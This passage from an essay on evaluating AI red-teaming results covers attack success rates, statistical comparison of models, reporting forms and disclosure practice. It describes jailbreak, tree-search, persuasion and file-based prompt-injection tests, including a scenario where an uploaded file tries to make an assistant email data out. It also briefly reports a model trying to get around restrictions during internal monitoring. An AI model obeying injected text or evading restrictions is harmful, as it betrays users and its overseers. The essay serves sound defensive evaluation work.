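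He also points out that tree search succeeded on fewer child-safety intents against Fable 5.1, and that a stronger attacker would not have made the model look safer. According to the text, the rate more than halved, but in the table it fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, a drop of slightly less than half. This is decent evidence of a real improvement on child safety, but a better attacker could still explain the increases elsewhere. His last reason is that the two attackers are similar in size and both from the Qwen family, but he replaced the old one because it was no longer the strongest available.

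The model that scored replies during the tree search also changed. Qwen3.7 Max scored them in the earlier round, but the attacker scored its own results in the attacks on Fable 5.1. This change could affect how many successful attacks never reached the judges.

Franco acknowledges that running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question. For persuasion this would take little work, because a tester could send the prompts saved from the Fable 5.1 test to Fable 5 and would need only one reply to each.

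The overall rates also depend on the mix of attacks and goals. Tree search succeeded on 667 intents for Opus 4.8 and 685 for Fable 5.1, so almost all of the gap between those two models comes from persuasion. Weighting the ten harm categories equally, instead of by number of intents, would reverse the models' order on tree search, with rates of about 8.4% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for Fable 5.1. The order in the first row also reverses if one or two judges' votes are enough for a success.

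The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both faced the same attacker and scorer in the same round. Fable 5 had the lower attack success rate under every voting rule. The main uncertainty is how much of the difference comes from Fable 5 returning no answer.

### Attempts that got no answer

An attack can succeed only if the system answers, so the rate has two parts:

$$\text{rate over all attempts}=\text{share answered}\times\text{rate among answered attempts}.$$

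For tree search, the published rates imply that Opus 4.8 answered about 84% of attempts and Fable 5 about 52%. Their success rates among answered attempts were almost equal, at 10.13% and 9.74%. Franco therefore attributes Fable 5's advantage under tree search largely to how often it declined to engage. The advantage is still real, because an attacker who gets an empty reply has failed.

Whether to leave out unanswered attempts depends on why the system didn't answer, which Franco does not establish. If the test's own connection failed, the tester should rerun those attempts or leave them out, because that fault won't stop attacks in ordinary use. If a safeguard blocked the reply and the deployed product has the same safeguard, the attempts belong in the denominator, because leaving them out would hide the safeguard's effect.

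Calculating the success rate over only the attempts a system answers can make a useful defence look harmful. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed against a system, and the operator then adds a filter that blocks 50 of the 100, including two that would have worked. Eight attacks now succeed, so the rate over all attempts falls from 10% to 8%, but the rate over the 50 answered attempts rises to 16%.

An operator whose own product won't have the filter needs a new test without it. The rate over all attempts underestimates how often attacks would succeed on that product. The rate among answered attempts isn't a safe substitute, because the attacks the filter blocked may differ from those it let through.

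Medical researchers have a similar problem, called truncation by death, when they compare the health of patients who survived a trial. According to *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, comparing survivors is biased if, for example, one treatment keeps more of the frail patients alive. In Franco's study, the attempts that Opus 4.8 answered may likewise differ from the smaller share that Fable 5 answered. The near-equal rates of 10.13% and 9.74% therefore don't show that the two models would do equally well on the same prompts.

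The parallel is limited because quality of life is undefined for a patient who has died, as *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* explains, whereas an unanswered attack clearly produced no harmful reply. The success rate over all attempts can therefore always be calculated, and it should come first in any comparison of deployed systems.

To compare how two models behave when they engage with a prompt, a tester can use only the prompts that both answered. *The estimands framework* describes the medical equivalent, which restricts the comparison to patients who would survive under either treatment. Doctors can't identify those patients directly because each one normally gets only one treatment, but a tester can send the same prompt to both models. This works for saved persuasion prompts but not for tree search, where the attacker writes different prompts depending on each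 model's replies.

Unanswered attempts do not explain the persuasion results, because the success rate among answered attempts was still nearly 14 times as high for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5. The main reason to doubt the comparison is still that the attacker changed. An operator considering Fable 5 for its low rates should also check how often it returns nothing in response to harmless requests.

### An interval on the difference

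Two rates that can be fairly compared may still differ only by chance. Checking whether their intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* warns against treating overlap as a formal comparison.

Suppose attacks succeed on 36 of 1,000 goals for system A and 20 of 1,000 for system B. The Wilson intervals, 2.6% to 4.9% and 1.3% to 3.1%, overlap. The tester should instead put an interval on the difference of 1.6 percentage points. For independent samples, Miller gives its standard error as

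$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}.$$

Here it is 0.74 points, so the interval runs from 0.2 to 3.0 points and excludes zero. For rates near zero, Newcombe's method is a better choice because it builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. It gives 0.1 to 3.1 points. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* reports that Newcombe found the method had better coverage than simpler methods.

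In Franco's study, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ by 3.0 points overall. Even if both attacks on an intent always had the same outcome, the interval would be 2.4 to 3.7, though larger clusters could widen it. For tree search alone, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.1, so the test doesn't show which of the two resists tree search better.

### Pairing results by goal

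If both systems faced the same goals, the tester can compare them goal by goal. This removes some of the noise that comes from having picked easy or hard goals. The totals for systems A and B might break down like this:

| | Attack on B succeeded | Attack on B failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on A succeeded | 12 | 24 |
| Attack on A failed | 8 | 956 |

With $n$ goals, of which $b$ fell only for A and $c$ only for B, the paired standard error is

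$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

That is 0.56 points, which narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 2.7.

McNemar's test uses only the 32 goals on which the results differ. If the systems were equally robust, each of those goals would be as likely to be a success against A alone as against B alone, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur 0.7% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give 3.0%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) finds the exact version of the test too cautious and recommends a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.5% here.

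An adaptive attacker sends different messages to each system, so the tester should pair the results by goal rather than by prompt. If each goal has several attempts, the tester can compare the two systems' averages on each goal. Miller also gives a clustered version of the paired standard error.

Pairing helps only if the systems tend to fail on the same intents. Tree search succeeded on 667 intents against Opus 4.8 and 685 against Fable 5.1. If all 667 were among the 685, the small difference would be extremely unlikely to be chance. If no intent succeeded against both models, the difference would be well within chance. The two models have quite different weak categories, so the overlap is probably far from complete, but confirming this requires results for each intent.

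### How many goals a comparison needs

Telling two low rates apart takes far more goals than putting an upper limit on one. Kaur considers a tester who wants to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of announcing an improvement that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If each system gets its own sample of prompts, the number per system is

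$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.014875}{0.005^2}\approx 3{,}679.$$

The test is one-sided, so it can detect only a fall in the rate. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per system. Ruling out a rate of 1% for a single system takes only 299 prompts, if none of them succeeds. The chance of detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% is 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400. A finding of "no significant difference" on either list is therefore weak evidence that a new version is no better.

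Pairing can reduce the number a great deal. The saving depends on how many of the goals that fall for the stronger system also fall for the weaker one:

| Overlap in failures | Goals needed |
|---|---|
| No more than chance | 3,679 |
| Half of the stronger system's failures | 2,467 |
| All of the stronger system's failures | 1,231 |

These figures use the same formula, with the variance of the paired difference in place of the sum in brackets. The last row is rough because the outcomes would differ on only about six of the 1,231 goals. Using the same goals for both systems halves the number that someone has to write, from 7,358 to 3,679, even if the overlap is no greater than chance.

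More attempts per goal can help if the tester is comparing the success rates of single attempts. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The probability of success varies widely across his questions, so the reduction may be different for a system that almost never fails.

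### Many models and many categories

Every extra comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. With the usual 5% threshold, at least one of the six comparisons showed a false difference in 19% of the simulations. When the paper compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, but only three did afterwards.

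Franco's study has 55 subcategories and three pairs of models, which makes 165 possible comparisons. If the models were identical, about eight of those would be expected to look significant at the 5% level. The tester can correct for this in several ways:

- Bonferroni's method divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 165 would need a p-value below 0.03%.
- Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It applies that limit to the smallest p-value, relaxes it slightly for the next, and stops at the first that fails.
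- Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the expected share of false findings among those announced. It suits a broad search for weak spots, and *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied it to 408 comparisons at once.

A tester who cares mainly about two or three categories can name them before the test and correct only for those. For instance, a company choosing a coding assistant might name cybersecurity, where tree search succeeded on 83 intents against Opus 4.8, 4 against Fable 5 and 8 against Fable 5.1. The difference between Opus 4.8 and either Fable model remains significant after any of these corrections.

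The evidence for other category results is much weaker. Franco reports that Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models in every category except child safety, where Fable 5.1 did slightly better. In that category, 75 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 77 against Fable 5, out of about 1,500 attempts on each model.

Comparing categories within one model is harder to justify. Tree search against Opus 4.8 succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety intents and 4.8% of privacy intents, but nobody has checked that the two sets are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The 18.6% rate is a good reason to look closely at child safety, but we can't conclude from the two rates that the model protects privacy better.

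## Writing the report and stating what it supports

Readers need to know how the tester produced a success rate to judge what it supports. Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for tests in which no attack succeeded. Several fields are hard to fill in, such as how often the same attacks would break a system known to be unsafe. The template has no field for the judge, although Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule. It also has no field for the burden on legitimate users.

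### A reporting form

The form below keeps the fields that most affect how someone reads a result and adds the missing ones.

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version and safeguards | Model version, system prompt, and which filters were on | Someone applies a rate measured with safeguards to a product that has none |
| Entry point | Where the hostile text came in: chat, file, web page or tool | Readers take a good chat result as evidence about uploaded files |
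| Goals | How many, of what kinds, and who chose them | Answers that nobody had forbidden count as breaches |
| Attack source and date | Who or what wrote the attacks, when, and against which system | Attacks written for an older model make a new one look stronger than it is |
| Attack budget | Attempts per goal, messages per attempt, and the stopping rule | Readers mistake the rate for one try for the rate against a persistent attacker |
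| Unit of analysis | Response, prompt, goal, scenario or campaign | Readers compare a rate per prompt with a rate per goal |
| Successes and trials | Both as whole numbers | Nobody can check the interval or combine the result with another test |
| Judge and its error | The scoring rule, the judge, and what people found when they checked it | False alarms can outnumber real successes without anyone noticing |
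| Interval and method | The limits, the confidence level and the formula | Readers treat a chance difference as a real one |
| Clustering | Which trials share a goal, template or scenario | The interval comes out too narrow |
| Cost to legitimate use | Ordinary tasks completed and harmless requests refused | A system that refuses everything gets the best score |
| Known exclusions | Attacks, languages and features left out, and runs that failed | Readers assume that the test covered them |

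The tester should fill in the first six fields before the test starts. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, so that nobody can change what counts as a success after seeing the results. For rare, catastrophic harms, the tester should also fill in the harder fields in Kaur's template, because finding no successful attacks with a catalogue of ordinary size provides little evidence about those harms.

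### A filled-in example

Suppose an insurer's staff upload letters and contracts to a document assistant that can summarise them and send email. A tester runs three tests in September. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Field | Catalogue | Multi-turn attacker | Injected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version and safeguards | Version 4.2, all production filters on | Same | Same |
| Entry point | Chat | Chat | Visible text in an uploaded file |
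| Goals | 400 forbidden requests in eight categories | 150 of the 400, drawn at random | 60 scenarios in which the file tries to make the assistant email data out |
| Attack source and date | Six public transformations, collected in June | One attacking model that reads the replies, run in September | Ten wordings per scenario, written in June against version 4.0 |
| Attack budget | Six prompts per goal | Up to three conversations of eight messages per goal, stopping at the first success | Ten runs per scenario |
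| Unit of analysis | Goal | Goal | Scenario |
| Successes and trials | 5 of 400 (9 of 2,400 prompts) | 18 of 150 (9 after one conversation, 14 after two) | 0 of 60 (0 of 600 runs) |
| Judge and its error | A model flagged 31 replies and people confirmed 9. They read 500 unflagged replies and found no successes | People read every conversation | Software checked for mail to the attacker's address |
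| 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.4% to 2.9% | 7.3% to 18.3% | Up to 4.9%, one-sided |
| Clustering | Six prompts per goal, counted as one trial | Up to three conversations per goal, counted as one trial | Five scenarios from each of 12 templates. The limit is 5.9% if outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1 |
| Cost to legitimate use | Refused 14 of 200 harmless requests with the same transformations | Broke off 2 of 50 harmless conversations | Completed 57 of 60 tasks with clean files and 51 with hostile ones |
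| Known exclusions | Languages other than English | Other attackers, other languages | Hidden text, metadata, images, and attacks revised against version 4.2 |

The interval for the catalogue leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is successful attacks among the unflagged replies. People read 500 of these replies and found no successes, but that still allows for a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 14 of the 2,369 unflagged replies. If each missed success were on a different goal not already counted, the assistant would have failed on 19 goals instead of five. That would be 4.8% of goals, well above the interval's upper limit of 2.9%. The tester should print the 4.8% figure next to the interval or have people read more replies.

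Generating the numbers in the text from the same file as the tables also helps keep the two consistent. In the conclusion of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco reports that Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attacks under the strongest attack family, but his table gives 91.5%.

### What each result lets the tester claim

Most people who hear about the test will hear only a one-sentence summary, so the testers should write that summary themselves.

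| Test | Supported | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Six well-known disguises, each tried once per goal, got harmful help on 5 of 400 goals (0.4% to 2.9%, before allowing for successes the judge missed) | The assistant blocks 99.6% of jailbreaks |
| Multi-turn attacker | One automated attacker, given up to three conversations per goal, reached 18 of 150 goals (7.3% to 18.3%) | One conversation in eight produces harmful content |
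| Injected files | No file made the assistant send data out in 60 scenarios, but attacks like these could still work in up to about 6% of similar scenarios | The assistant is immune to prompt injection |

The 99.6% is calculated per prompt instead of per goal, and the claim based on it generalizes from six old tricks to all jailbreaks. The second overclaim errs in the other direction by applying a rate for software pursuing forbidden goals to conversations in general. The third generalizes too far from a small test that used only visible text and attacks written for an earlier version.

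Kaur ranks claims by how many independent trials they need. If no attack succeeds, any number of trials supports an upper limit on the success rate. Halving the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% takes 138 trials with no successes, and cutting those odds to a tenth takes 458. By this ranking, the 60 file scenarios support only an upper limit.

Overclaims also appear in coverage of real results. The Decoder reported Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios under a headline suggesting that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based injection. The article mentions that the result applies to Anthropic's own software, but the headline omits this. OpenAI handled a similar result more carefully. In one test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a decoy planted in the test infrastructure, and OpenAI explains in the system card that this doesn't show the model would respect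 every boundary in real use.

### What developers publish

Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result included an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none included the information needed to account for clustering. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it predates all the 2026 system cards discussed here.

The GPT-6 Astra card is much better. OpenAI describes where the jailbreak prompts came from, states that the production safeguards were off, gives 95% intervals for the fixed test and plots the multi-turn result against the attacker's budget. The card also reports how the model handles legitimate requests. It gives percentages rather than counts for the fixed test, although the widths of the intervals suggest roughly 330 to 420 prompts per category if OpenAI treated the prompts as independent. The description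 of the jailbreak tests gives no error rate for the judge.

OpenAI also warns against comparing the card's scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. Nineteen days after publication, the company corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. It recorded the correction in a dated change log at the top of the card, which is good practice for any report that people will quote.

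Anthropic publishes more detail than the others on prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.6 card separates success rates by surface, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Such detail lets others report how the rates vary with the conditions. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025) gave the rates for that earlier model at one, ten and a hundred attempts. VentureBeat also reports that when Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding, Anthropic disclosed this in the model's card and gave the numbers.

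But Anthropic has also dropped its measure of direct injection, which makes it harder to follow progress from year to year. It also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6, which it disclosed and considered a small risk. A tester who does the same should mention it in the judge field, since an error in that software could affect every result.

Google and Meta published much less in the documents that VentureBeat compared. In the Gemini 3 model card, Google claims "increased resistance to prompt injections" but, according to VentureBeat, reports only improvements over earlier models, not absolute success rates. Google's separate safety-framework report covers red teaming, but not for injection. Meta published success rates with and without its guardrails on the public AgentDojo benchmark, but these measure the guardrails rather than how a model performs in a deployed product.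 VentureBeat compared the documents in the first half of 2026, so newer ones may contain more.

Gray Swan's outside tests of models from both companies fill part of the gap. A buyer still needs the vendor to confirm in writing which configuration a figure describes.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, but it mostly concerns tests of ability. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on running benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for claims that stay within the test's scope.

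A second publication, summarised in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set has a wider interval because it accounts for the choice of test questions, so two models can differ significantly on the test but not on the wider set. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they mean and what statistical assumptions they made. It demonstrated the method on science, reasoning and general-knowledge questions, not on attacks, but red-team reports need the same distinction.

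NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by an international network of government AI institutes, recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. This applies equally to red teaming, although the network left red-team testing and the interpretation of results out of scope. A footnote cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evidence that evaluation results are reproducible and hold outside the test. None of this guidance provides a standard format for reporting attack success rates, so testers will have to adopt one themselves.

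### From a test rate to harm in use

Operators often want to know how many harmful replies or actions their product will produce. Franco writes that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates like those in his study are "not a rounding error but a steady, reproducible stream of harmful outputs".

The 5.76% for Opus 4.8 is a share of attempts in which an attacking program pursued a harmful goal. Most users are presumably doing something else, so the rate shouldn't be applied to all of a million daily interactions, which would give 57,600 harmful outputs a day. The expected number would be about six a day if one interaction in 10,000 were an attack of this kind, and 576 if one in 100 were. The study has no data on which of these proportions is closer to the real one.

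The units don't match either, because half of the attempts were tree searches that could each send about two dozen prompts. Franco also acknowledges that a production service's filters and monitoring would lower the rate. The rest of his sentence, which describes the harmful outputs as available to anyone willing to keep trying, has better support. His results show that software can find these outputs without an expert's help, but not how many people are trying.

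An operator who wants an estimate has to add up the different kinds of attacker:

$$\text{expected successes per day}=\sum_i N_i\,s_i.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of attempts per day by attackers of type $i$, and $s_i$ is their success rate. Suppose the insurer sees 200 casual attempts a day with old tricks, which work on 9 of 2,400 prompts, and five conversations a day with attackers as capable as the one in the multi-turn test, who succeed on 9 of 150 goals in one conversation. The expected number of successes is

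$$200\times 0.375\% + 5\times 6\% = 0.75+0.30 = 1.05.$$

The casual attackers account for most of these successes but not necessarily for most of the harm. If they mainly get rude jokes, and the capable attackers get help with fraud that does ten times as much damage per success, the capable attackers cause 80% of the harm. The tests measure only the two success rates, so the operator needs other sources for the number of attackers of each kind and the damage per success. Even the measured success rates may be too low, because real attackers choose the goals that work and share what they find.

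Logs can help estimate how often attacks occur. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain only one on average, so the operator should also review messages that a filter flags as suspicious. Counting only the attacks the filter catches would miss the ones most likely to have succeeded. In a report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, so operators have few established methods to follow.

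Some developers publish rates based on use. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found it trying to get around restrictions, or in rarer cases to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Readers can multiply this rate by the number of similar completions, which gives fewer than 100 cases per million. But the rate covers the model's own misbehaviour rather than attacks by outsiders, and it includes only what the monitoring caught.

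### How far test prompts resemble real requests

In the comparison described at the start, Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were quite unlike ordinary users' queries, which supports the case against multiplying by traffic. The two test sets also differed from each other about as much as from the queries, so using both doesn't make a test much more representative of ordinary use.

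The test sets' designers wanted harmful requests, which most people don't make, so this is not a defect. It matters more how closely the prompts resemble what attackers send, and measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing test sets. Even then, similar wording would not show that the test prompts succeed as often as real attacks, since two prompts can look alike and have very different chances of getting past a defence.

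An operator with its own logs can do better than this. The insurer could remove personal details from the attacks it has detected and compare their goals and methods with those in the catalogue. If half of the detected attacks involve forged claim letters and the catalogue has none, the tester can add some.

### When to test again

A new model version needs a full retest, even if the vendor describes it as a minor update. In Franco's study, persuasion worked far more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. The attacking model also changed, which may explain part of the rise, but an operator who relied on the Fable 5 assessment would have had no warning of the rise. Franco therefore recommends assessing every version and every category of harm separately, which seems right for any category where a failure would be serious.

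Smaller changes require only the tests whose results they could affect. If the insurer lets the assistant search a shared folder, the tester needs to run an injection test for that folder. If a filter changes, the tester needs to rerun the attacks it should stop and the harmless requests it might block. When the judge changes, the tester can score the saved replies again without repeating the attacks.

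A result can also go out of date while the system stays the same. The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in coding rose from under 3% to 91% when Anthropic switched to a stronger version of the same attacker. The tester should rerun the adaptive tests when a much better attack appears, and after any real incident that the earlier tests did not predict.

Vendors can update a hosted model without the operator noticing, so a small catalogue is worth running every week. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect two or three a year. The operator should repeat the run before acting on an alarm, unless the failure is serious enough to switch off a feature at once.

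### What to withhold

Readers need the rates, counts, scoring rule, types of attack goal and general attack methods, but not the exact wording of attacks that still work, harmful replies in full, or details of which filter failed on which input. The tester should give the withheld material to the developer privately and agree on a date for publishing what is safe to publish after a fix.

Franco illustrates his results by printing several of the original harmful requests with the first few words of each reply, cut off before anything useful to an attacker. He leaves out the rewritten prompts that succeeded. This is a reasonable compromise, because most people could write the plain requests themselves. A reader can see what kind of failure occurred but can't check whether the rest of each reply was harmful.

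Independent reviewers can check a private catalogue if the tester gives them access under controlled conditions. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold whole test sets in this way, which would also keep developers from training on them. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the catalogue file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A reviewer who later receives the file can use the hash to check whether it is the catalogue that the tester used.
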